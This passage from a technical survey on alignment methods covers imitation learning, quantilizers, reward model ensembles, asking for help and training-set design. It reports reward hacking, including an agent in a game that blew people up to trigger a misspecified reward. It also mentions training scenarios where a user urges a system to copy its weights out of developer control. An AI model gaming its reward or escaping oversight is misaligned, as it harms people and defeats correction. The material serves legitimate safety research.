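Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds, starting with the expert in control and gradually handing over to the learner, so that the learner trains on situations its own behaviour leads to. This gave better guarantees, and better results in a racing game and a version of *Mario Bros.* In a later method called DAgger, the learner acts and the expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reaches. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give DAgger's guarantee in terms of $\mu$, the most loss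 that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. The total loss grows in proportion to $\mu T$, where $T$ is the length of the task, so it is linear in $T$ if the expert can always recover with little loss.

Both methods need an expert on hand during training, which is often expensive or impossible. Foster and colleagues found that a learner that has only recordings can often avoid the quadratic growth by using log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Developers already use this loss to train language models on demonstrations.

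Log loss helps because its sum over the steps of a demonstration equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole demonstration. A count of wrong steps treats a hundred mistakes in one task the same as one mistake in each of a hundred tasks, although the second may ruin a hundred tasks instead of one.

The advantage of working with whole demonstrations is easiest to see when the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic. Suppose a policy departs from the expert at some point in a fraction $p$ of tasks. By the same argument as for a training error of zero, a policy from a class $\Pi$ that matches all of $n$ independent demonstrations has, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

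$$p \le \frac{\ln|\Pi| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Until the learner first departs from what the expert would do, it sees what the expert would have seen. Its chance $p$ of ever departing is therefore the same on its own runs as on the expert's, and the bound applies to both. With $2^{1000}$ candidate policies, 100,000 demonstrations and $\delta$ at 1%, $p$ is at most about 0.7%, however long the task is. If a task is worth at most $R$ points, the expected loss is at most $Rp$. When each of the task's $T$ steps is worth up to one point, $R$ equals $T$, so the bound on the loss grows linearly with the length of the task.

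The class must contain the expert's policy, and the policy must use the same parameters at every step. If each step instead has its own rule, chosen from $2^{1000}$ possibilities, a hundred-step task has $2^{100{,}000}$ candidate policies. The bound on $p$ then rises to about 69%, and the quadratic growth returns. It can also return when the expert acts partly at random, although Foster and colleagues prove linear growth for such experts under a condition similar to DAgger's requirement that mistakes be easy to recover from.

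In Foster and colleagues' experiments, policies copied a trained agent in a walking simulation and an Atari game. With the total reward scaled to the same range for every task length, longer tasks caused no extra loss. Length also made little difference in text generation, though those results were less clear. The researchers acknowledge that engineers see drift in practice. They say that imitation from recordings is probably unstable in many applications, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

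Human demonstrations fit the favourable case badly. Different people write different answers to the same question, and so does the same person on different days, so the expert acts partly at random. Also, probably no manageable class of policies contains an exact description of how people write.

### Learning which answers are correct

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, assume only that the rule for what counts as correct, a reward function $r$, belongs to a known finite class $\mathcal{R}$. The demonstrator can choose among correct answers in any way, so the learner doesn't need a model of the demonstrator. This helps because a mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation, and predicting which one a particular student will write is much harder than knowing what makes a solution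 correct.

Under this assumption, training by maximum likelihood can fail. Suppose every question has a cautious answer and a confident one, and there are two candidate rules. Only the cautious answer is correct under one rule, while both are correct under the other. If the demonstrator always gives the cautious answer, both rules fit the demonstrations. The policy that maximises likelihood copies the demonstrator on questions it has seen, but on new questions it may give any answer that is correct under either rule, including the confident one every time. More demonstrations don't help if nearly all test questions are new.

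Maximum likelihood can still fail if we repair it by considering only policies that spread their probability evenly over the correct answers. Suppose a demonstrator always gives the same answer to a certain question. Under rule A, that answer and 99 others are correct. Under rule B, the correct answers are that answer and 100 others, none of which are correct under rule A. Maximum likelihood favours rule A because it gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/101. If rule B is true, the resulting policy is right only 1% of the time.

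These examples show where the guarantee fails more than how language models are likely to behave. A real network that had seen only cautious answers would probably keep giving them because of its inductive bias, but likelihood alone doesn't ensure this.

Joshi and colleagues' own method starts by giving every candidate rule a weight of 1. For each question, it does the following:

1. It gives the answer with the greatest total weight of rules accepting it.
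2. It then sees a demonstrated correct answer, and sets the weight of every rule that rejects the demonstration to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the answer it gave.

The learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, however many questions it faces, even though nobody tells it whether its own answers were correct. The proof relies on the total weight never rising above $|\mathcal{R}|$. The learner's answer has at least as much weight behind it as the demonstration does, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds. The true rule accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes, the true rule's weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed $|\mathcal{R}|$.

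With $2^{1000}$ candidate rules, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, or 1% of 100,000 questions. A plain majority vote among the rules that fit the data could make as many as $2^{1000}-1$ mistakes in the worst case, because a mistake may eliminate only one rule. For $m$ questions drawn independently, a version of the method has an expected error of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$ on new questions. If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible average reward by $\Delta$, the learner falls short of the demonstrator by at most the order of

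$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}.$$

Ignoring constants, the bound for the same class and 100,000 demonstrations is about 0.7 percentage points when the demonstrator is perfect and 3.3 when the demonstrator is wrong 10% of the time. The demonstrator's own errors add to these figures.

This guarantee covers the learner's answers even when they look nothing like the demonstrations, because it relies on the class of rules containing the true rule, rather than on closeness to human behaviour as it would for an imitator. If the true rule isn't in the class, the guarantee fails. In the simple version of the method, a single wrong demonstration can also permanently eliminate the true rule, while the general version only reduces its weight.

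The class must also be small. For a reward model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, this bound allows up to 128 billion mistakes, and no computer could store a weight for each possible setting of those parameters. Hanneke and colleagues list the restriction to finite classes as one of the result's main limitations. They also describe an extension in which the learner gives $k$ answers and only one needs to be correct. This replaces $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ with $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal{R}|$. Giving seven answers would cut the error bound to a third, but someone would still have to pick out the correct one.

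### Choosing among human-like actions

Joshi and colleagues aim to match the demonstrator. A system can do better while keeping a link to human behaviour by selecting from the things people might do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called such a system a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of some base distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. If $q$ is 1, it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

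Its guarantee follows from a cap on probabilities. Keeping only the top fraction $q$ means dividing the remaining probabilities by $q$ so that they add up to 1, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. The earlier bound for a change of distribution therefore applies with $C = 1/q$. If $\mu$ is the base distribution and $\pi$ the quantilizer's policy, any harm $c$ that is never negative satisfies

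$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[c].$$

Nobody has to know what the harm is, and the score can be wrong in any way.

With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If one human-like action in a million causes a disaster that costs \$10 million, the average cost is \$10 per action. The quantilizer's average cost is then at most \$1,000 per action, and it causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 actions. If one human-like action in a hundred caused a disaster, the bound on the quantilizer's disaster rate would be 100%, which would rule nothing out.

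Taylor also showed that quantilizers achieve the highest expected score of any policy with this guarantee. If a policy made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base distribution does, a harm confined to that action would break the guarantee. A quantilizer maximizes expected score under this $1/q$ cap by giving each action as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the highest-scoring, until the total reaches 1.

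MIRI gives the example of a system meant to reduce cancer rates. A plan to give people some other fatal illness might get a high score if the scoring is flawed, but hardly any human-like plan involves this, so the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it. For the same reason, it is unlikely to build a maximiser and hand the job over to it, which would be an easy way for a system to satisfy a rule such as "do well enough".

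The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, which a developer would have to learn from a finite number of human actions. If the learned distribution is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the real one, and people cause a disaster with probability $p$, the quantilizer's bound becomes $(p+\varepsilon)/q$. With $q = 0.01$, an error of 1% makes the bound useless, and an error of 0.1% leaves a possible disaster rate of about 10%. Joshi and colleagues restate a standard guarantee for maximum likelihood, which puts the distance at no more than

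$$\sqrt{\frac{6\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}}$$

after $m$ demonstrations, if the class $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator. For $2^{1000}$ policies and $\delta$ of 1%, this is about 20% with 100,000 demonstrations. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 4.2 billion. A particular model may be much closer to human behaviour than this worst case, but the bound wouldn't show it.

Rare disasters are a problem even when the developer can draw on real human actions directly. Suppose a million recorded actions include no disaster. The developer can then be 99% confident only that people cause fewer than about 4.6 disasters per million actions. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could still cause up to about 460 per million. That rate may be tolerable for some disasters, but it clearly isn't for irreversible ones.

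Taylor found that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions have very good or very bad expected results. Surgery is a plausible example, since some operations kill patients but surgeons operate because many more lives are saved. The quantilizer's bound counts only the deaths, and allows up to $1/q$ times as many. If the score measures something else, such as cost, the number of lives saved may not increase too.

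The bound is weakest for long sequences of individually ordinary acts. If a purchasing assistant chooses each order from the top half of human-like orders, any one order becomes at most twice as likely, but a given sequence of twenty can become $2^{20}$ times as likely, or about a million. If it chooses from the top 1% ($q = 0.01$), three orders are enough to reach that factor. When each order does its harm separately, the total harm in the top-half case is still at most twice the human total. But twenty ordinary orders could together buy up a region's supply of some medicine, a combination that people ordering independently would almost never produce.

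The assistant could instead quantilize whole sequences, choosing from the top 1% of human-like twenty-order plans. This restores the bound of a factor of 100, even if the orders interact. But if the selection is spread evenly over the twenty orders, it is only about as strict as keeping the best 79% of options for each one, so each order stays close to what a person would have chosen.

### Extending human judgements to new actions

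A quantilizer needs scores for the actions it chooses between, and people will have judged few of them. How well those judgements generalise to the rest depends on which actions the learner represents as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether they generalise better when the learner's measure of similarity is closer to people's.

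The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and asked people to rate them from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. People also judged how similar pairs of actions were. The researchers obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language models. A simple learning agent used each model's scores as its fixed representation of the actions, and predicted an action's rating from the ratings of actions that were similar according to those scores.

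Wynn and colleagues measured representational alignment by the Spearman correlation between a model's similarity scores and people's. This correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 when the model and the people rank all the pairs in the same order. The agents first chose among 25 of the actions 1,000 times, each time receiving a reward close to the human rating. They then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

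A small case from the paper's theory shows why similarity matters. Suppose an agent has learned the ratings $y_1$ and $y_2$ of two actions, measured from the average. If the similarity of the two is $s$ and each has similarity $k$ to a new action, on a scale where an action's similarity to itself is 1, the predicted rating of the new action is

$$\frac{k\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + s}.$$

If both known actions are kinds of theft rated 30 points below average, with $s = 0.5$, and the new action is another kind of theft, with $k = 0.6$, the prediction is 24 points below average. An agent that sees little connection between the new theft and the old ones, with $k = 0.1$, predicts only 4 points below. If $k$ stays at 0.6 and $s$ falls by the same amount, to 0, the prediction changes less, to 36 points below. In general, Wynn and colleagues predict that errors about how new actions relate to known ones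 do more damage than errors about how known actions relate to each other.

The results mostly agreed. The table gives the correlation between representational alignment and the average rating of the actions that agents chose from the 25 unseen ones.

| Quality | Alignment over all pairs | Alignment between seen and unseen actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.77 |
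| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.06 |

Of the ten qualities, only difficulty showed no benefit on unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ so much in what they consider difficult.

The language models differ in many ways besides their similarity scores, so these correlations alone don't prove that human-like similarity caused the improvement. Two further experiments support that explanation. In the first, gradually shifting a model's scores towards the human ones improved its agent's performance for every model. In the second, during the learning phase for morality, an agent with the human scores took about 38 actions rated below 50 in 1,000 turns, while an agent that judged similarity by the length of the description took 594. The second agent did better when the reward was the length of the description, which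 suggests that human-like representations help with learning human values in particular, and not with every task.

The benefit was less consistent during the learning phase. Agents with more human-like representations earned higher average rewards on all ten qualities, but for a few, such as integrity, they took slightly more bad actions.

The study used only 50 actions, all from one category of an ethics dataset, and averaged ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States. The unseen actions were ordinary things a person might do. The results therefore support extending human judgements to new actions of familiar kinds, but the study didn't test a system that searches for unfamiliar kinds of action.

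### Guarantee against performance

An error bound proved on human examples applies better to a system that stays close to those examples, but staying close also limits how far the system can outperform them. Quantilizers make this tradeoff easy to calculate. Suppose the scores of human-like actions are normally distributed and accurate except that they miss some harm, which averages 0.001 standard deviations per action. The last column shows the average gain in score minus the largest harm the bound allows.

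| Fraction kept ($q$) | Largest increase in harm | Average gain in score | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.67 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 3.37 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | 3.96 | −6.04 |

Each row keeps a tenth as many actions as the one before. The harm limit grows tenfold with each row, but the gain in score grows by less and less. The guarantee is therefore best at a moderate setting, as with the limited optimisation that Marklund and colleagues studied. A developer can't find the best setting without an estimate of the hidden harm. The real result may be far better than the guarantee, because the last column assumes all the harm falls on the highest-scoring actions.

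The cap on probabilities applies to excellent actions as well as terrible ones. Suppose a person asked to propose a treatment for a disease would propose a cure one time in a billion. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would propose it at most once in ten million attempts. To propose it reliably, $q$ would have to be about a billionth, and a disaster that people cause one time in a billion could then happen every time without violating the bound.

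Copying more skilled people eases the conflict somewhat. Leading specialists propose good treatments more often than the average person does, and probably propose dangerous ones less often, so a quantilizer based on them could choose better treatments at the same $q$. But there are fewer specialists to provide examples, so the learned base distribution has a larger error, which the bound multiplies by $1/q$.

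## Which changes to the data or the learner narrow the gap?

Most remedies researchers have tried address distribution shift. A developer can collect labels on situations the system itself creates, or make the system cautious where its training data provide little information. When several value functions fit the data, the developer needs more varied examples or a learner with better assumptions. None of these remedies on its own corrects a mistake that all the annotators make.

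### Labels on the system's own behaviour

An imitator that has only recordings of an expert gets no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, supplies them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
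2. The learner performs the task, and the expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reached.
3. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

In early rounds, the expert can take over some of the time so that a poorly trained learner doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better learner would never reach.

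The guarantee depends on training on the whole collection. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error of a policy $\pi$ in the situations that round $i$'s policy, $\pi_i$, reaches. If each round's policy is the one with the lowest total error on the data so far, then for suitable loss functions

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N} + \gamma_N,$$

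where $\gamma_N$ goes to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows. The left side averages each policy's error in its own situations, and at least one policy does no worse than the average. That policy's error, in the situations it brings about itself, is therefore at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$.

After enough rounds, the extra loss over a task of $T$ steps is at most about $\mu T\varepsilon_N$, where $\mu$ is again the most loss that one wrong action can add. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $\mu$ is of order $T$ and the bound is no better than the one for training on recordings alone. The error $\varepsilon_N$ can also be larger than the error on the expert's recordings, because the policy must handle messier situations.

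Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track floating in space, where a learner steered using a small image of the screen. When it trained only on a human driver's laps, more laps brought no improvement, because they were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, learners trained on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert, a planning program, always jumped from further away. DAgger's learners got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those situations.

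For a language model, the equivalent is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, argue that a fixed dataset can hardly cover the answers a trained policy gives. In an earlier RLHF experiment they cite, the average ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and under the starting policy exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. With ratios that large, the bound that multiplies average error by the largest ratio is too loose to be useful.

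Their method trains a preference model to predict which of two answers is better, then uses it to improve the policy. It next collects comparisons between the new policy's answers and those of a second policy, chosen to differ from the new one where the preference model is least certain. In practice, they approximated the second policy by taking the best of four answers from the new policy. They retrained the preference model on all the data after each round.

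After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way won 78% of comparisons against one trained on a fixed dataset. Another language model was both the annotator and the judge of those comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge instead, GPT-4 rated the new model's answers above its own 17.7% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the model trained on fixed data. Finding the best of four answers takes several judgements, so some of the gain may come from extra labelling.

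New labels correct the reward model's scores for answers it overrates, unless annotators overrate those answers too, in which case each round of labelling confirms the error.

### When no single decision matters much

Both methods let the system make some bad decisions before anyone corrects them. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano argues that this is acceptable if a few bad decisions can't do much harm. When the system's inputs change, it may behave badly for a while, but the developer retrains it on the new cases and the total harm stays small, so nobody has to anticipate the difficult cases.

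To make this precise, let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost if the system behaves as intended from then on. Let $k$ be the number of decisions that go by before the developer can retrain on an earlier one. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is a total loss of at most the order of

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

compared with a system that behaved as intended throughout.

Suppose a decision can cost at most \$1 and retraining lags 1,000 decisions behind. Ignoring constants, the upper bound on average loss is 10 cents per decision over 100 million decisions and 1 cent over 10 billion. Over the first million, the bound is \$1 or more, so it guarantees nothing beyond the \$1 maximum already assumed.

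Christiano compares histories in which the actual system makes the first few decisions and an ideal one makes the rest. Each history differs from the next only in which system makes one particular decision, and the resulting differences in loss add up to the whole loss, so training can reduce the total by reducing the loss from each decision. For convex loss functions, which have no false minimum where training can get stuck, standard gradient descent achieves the $\sqrt{T}$ rate. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar.

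The argument assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is. Christiano assumes this to separate distribution shift from the problem of finding a good objective, which he thinks is the main remaining difficulty. A commenter on the post considers the low-stakes problem close to solved, though without a formal proof. Annotators' shared biases are a reason to doubt this view.

The main objection is that some errors are irreversible. The number $\rho$ has to cover the worst decision the system could make. If one decision could destroy \$10 billion, the limit over 10 billion decisions rises from 1 cent to \$100 million per decision. Christiano accepts this. His low-stakes condition requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or seize resources, and he treats catastrophes as a separate problem that is harder to define. He also warns that many small changes could add up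 to a disaster if people can't understand what the system is doing.

In the racing game, the learner could learn by falling because the kart went back to the middle of the track after every fall, but a car that falls off a mountain road can't be reset this way.

### Caution where reward models disagree

If a mistake is too harmful to make even once, the system can't learn to avoid it by making it. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimates would help, but nobody can compute them exactly for neural networks. A common substitute is to train a group of reward models for the same purpose, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the main way to measure uncertainty in reward models.

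In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance. Suppose four models give a bad answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a better answer 1.5. The bad answer has the higher average, 2 against 1.5, but the better answer wins if the lowest score is used, 1.5 against 1.

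| Combined score | Bad answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lowest | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0 | 1.5 |

The average picks the bad answer because of one faulty member, while the two cautious rules pick the better one.

The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Coste and colleagues selected the best of $N$ answers, with $N$ up to 12,500. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score didn't fall at high $N$ under either cautious rule, but it did under the plain average when labels were noisy.

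In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall in gold score, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the fall, which reduced performance considerably. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth made little difference. These gains added to those from larger reward models and more data.

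These results probably overstate how well ensembles work, because the wrong labels were random and the gold standard had no shared human bias for the members to learn. In a later, similar experiment, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output layers, which needs less computation, did about as well as three separate reward models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human-annotated data and found a less complete fix. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. Reward models trained on comparisons can each add a different constant to all their scores for a prompt, which would make the lowest of five scores meaningless. To make the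 scores comparable before combining them, the team added a small training penalty that keeps the scores for each pair of answers centred near zero.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For the largest models on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, and larger models still did so.

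Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. Both did better than single reward models, but training could still exploit weaknesses in even the more varied ensembles. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic formats.

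Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how shared errors limit what an ensemble can do. Suppose each of $J$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $c$. The variance of the averaged error is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,c\right).$$

Averaging five uncorrelated ensemble members cuts the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $0.2\sigma^2$. If the correlation between members is 0.5, averaging five cuts it only to $0.6\sigma^2$, and no number of members can bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$. Averaging a hundred such members reduces the variance slightly less than averaging two independent ones.

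If the errors are normally distributed and the assistant picks the answer with the highest average score out of 1,000, the bound on how much it overrates its choice is $3.7\sigma$ for one reward model. Averaging five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers the bound to $2.9\sigma$, and averaging infinitely many lowers it to $2.6\sigma$. These figures exclude any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt, because such an error can't affect the choice.

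Disagreement is a poor guide to this danger. Its expected size is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-c),$$

so for a given $\sigma$, members agree most when their errors are most alike. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every member overrates an answer by two points, the scores are exactly what they would be if the answer were two points better.

Detecting an error that all members of an ensemble share requires a check from outside the ensemble. One stronger judge isn't enough, because its own random errors look the same as shared errors. Two checks with independent errors, such as a program that verifies answers and an unrelated judge, can distinguish the two kinds of error.

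### Asking for help

An unsure system can ask a person instead of relying on a cautious score. Soares doubted that a system would ask the right questions in time. In a simple setting, though, a learner can be guaranteed to ask whenever it needs to. It keeps every candidate function that fits the labels so far, answers when they all give the same output, and asks when they don't. If the true function is one of the candidates and the labels are correct, the learner never gives a wrong answer.

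How many questions the learner must ask depends on the class of candidate scoring functions. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of 50 known features, and people can give exact scores. The learner can then calculate an answer's score without asking if the answer's features are a weighted combination of the features of answers people have already scored, so it needs at most 50 questions. If the class has no such structure, the learner may need almost as many questions as there are candidates.

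A similar method works for imitating a person who acts partly at random. The learner gives each candidate description of the person a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it watches the person act. It keeps the candidates whose weight has stayed above a small threshold $\alpha$. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest probability that any remaining candidate assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder, $q$, is the probability that the learner asks the person to act instead.

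As long as the true description remains, the learner itself takes an action no more often than the person would. Including the times when the person acts, the action's total probability is at most $1+q$ times what it would be if the person always acted. If the values of $q$ can never add up to more than $Q$ over the task, a disaster that the person would cause with probability $p$ now has probability at most

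$$p\,e^{Q},$$

plus the chance that the learner wrongly drops the true description. With $Q = 3$, the first term is about 20 times $p$. An ordinary imitator's bound, $p + \varepsilon$, can be thousands of times $p$ when the disaster is rare.

The guarantee depends on the prior. If the true description starts with weight $w$, the chance that its weight ever falls below $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. To keep this bound at one in a million when $w$ is 0.001, $\alpha$ must be $10^{-9}$, so the learner drops a wrong candidate only after very strong evidence. If $2^{1000}$ candidates start with equal weight, $\alpha$ must be smaller than $2^{-1000}$, and the learner may keep asking for a very long time. If no candidate describes the person correctly, there is no guarantee.

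Nobody can list every candidate for a large neural network, so developers would have to use something like disagreement among an ensemble of models to decide when the system should ask. If all the models make the same mistake, the system won't ask.

Gleave and Irving (2022), as reported by Afrin and Shihab, found that choosing comparisons to label by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' later results. Gaikwad's favourable bound assumes that something flags the hard cases, and an ordinary ensemble may not flag them reliably.

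### More varied examples

When the training data never separate two features, better data may help more than a better measure of uncertainty. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training AI systems on the kinds of decisions people worry about most, rather than hoping that good behaviour in chats and small tasks will carry over. In one scenario, a user argues convincingly that the system should copy its own weights out of its developer's control. In another, the system encounters a strong argument that its real goal differs from the one in its instructions. A developer would generate many versions of each scenario, varying the setting, details and length.

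The author compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. If the training images show only forks with three to five tines, the network may fail on a fork with two. Because the number of tines is relevant, someone has to decide which unusual objects count as forks and label them. Varying irrelevant features, such as lighting and surface patterns, teaches the network to ignore them.

Breaking an accidental link between a feature and the right decision takes few examples once somebody has thought of it. Suppose a developer lists 1,000 yes-or-no features that might accompany the right decision by chance, and sets each one at random in every example. After 30 examples, the chance that any of them has matched the right decision every time is about one in a million. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that moving the coin in 2% of training levels made a large difference.

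Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter. If the researchers in the tank story had thought of the weather, they could have photographed tanks in the sun. Dubiński and colleagues' poisonous fish recipes led a model to misbehave on questions about shipping, a connection few developers would have thought to test. General safety examples also did little in *ContextLift*'s experiments.

Developers can describe an opportunity to take control in a training example, but a capable system may recognise that it isn't real.

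The proposal's author also worries that training a system to reach approved conclusions about its goals could give false confidence if the rest of its training rewards something else. Suppose developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly and then, as a last step, train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A system that reasons well might decide that this conclusion is mistaken. The author expects the approach to be useful only alongside other methods, and says that little research has tested it on alignment directly.

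### Correcting a suspected error

A system might detect on its own that its data do not separate two features. One demonstration uses a simple computer game called Humans, in which the player helps people cross the screen past obstacles. Drilling removes an obstacle safely. Making a person explode also clears obstacles, but kills that person and anyone nearby, and a large yellow frowning face then appears.

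A learner was trained on a human player's successful games, in which each rescue counted as a reward. Each rescue also lengthened a yellow score bar, and the learned reward depended mostly on the bar. When a person was blown up, a frowning face appeared and covered the bar with yellow, which triggered the learned reward more strongly than a rescue did. An agent trained on this reward blew people up one after another.

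A classifier detected the problem by comparing images of high-reward moments from the human's games with images from the agent's own play. It separated them almost immediately, and more easily than it separated early levels from later ones. This showed that the agent was earning its reward in a new way. The learner then trained a second reward function, adding the agent's high-scoring moments as examples of low reward. An agent trained on the lower of the two rewards saved nearly everyone. Averaging the two rewards with equal weight gave unstable results, and giving more weight to the original was disastrous.

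The frowning face triggered the learned reward in every training run, so the members of an ordinary ensemble would all have made the same error. The correction avoids this by building a second reward function that assigns a different reward to the suspicious behaviour.

However, the classifier detects only whether behaviour is new, not whether it is bad. If the agent had found a better way to save people, its high-scoring moments would also have looked unfamiliar, and the cautious rule could have rejected them. The method worked here partly because good play looked much like the human's games. Quantilizers have a similar limitation. The agent could instead show a person both kinds of high-reward moment and ask whether both are good.

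### How values depend on one another

A developer could also build in de Font-Reaulx's assumption that people want most things for the sake of more basic ones. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much the person values the outcome $o$ for its own sake. The impact on another outcome $x_i$ is how much the expected value from $x_i$ changes if $o$ happens, compared with $o$ not happening.

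His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, staying well is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth 10 to her, apart from anything she likes or dislikes about getting it. A system given only this total couldn't work out the value of anything else. If it also had the reason for the total, it could infer that a treatment cutting the risk to 1% would be worth 14, and that the vaccine would be worth nothing if she were already immune.

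De Font-Reaulx points out that inverse reinforcement learning could easily treat vaccination as rewarding in itself. A system that models the reasons behind choices can infer from Miriam's decision to get vaccinated that she wants to avoid flu. He argues that statistical prediction from other people's choices works for recommending music but can't cover outcomes that have never happened before.

With such a structure, a mistake about one basic value would affect everything that depends on that value. If the system valued flu at −10 instead of −100, it would undervalue every way of preventing flu by a factor of ten. If it had no basic value for privacy, it could misjudge every outcome that affects privacy.

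The system also has to separate what a person values from what they believe. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking because they wrongly think it hardly affects their health. He leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the facts. He reports no experiment, so it remains unknown how well a system could learn such a structure from real people.
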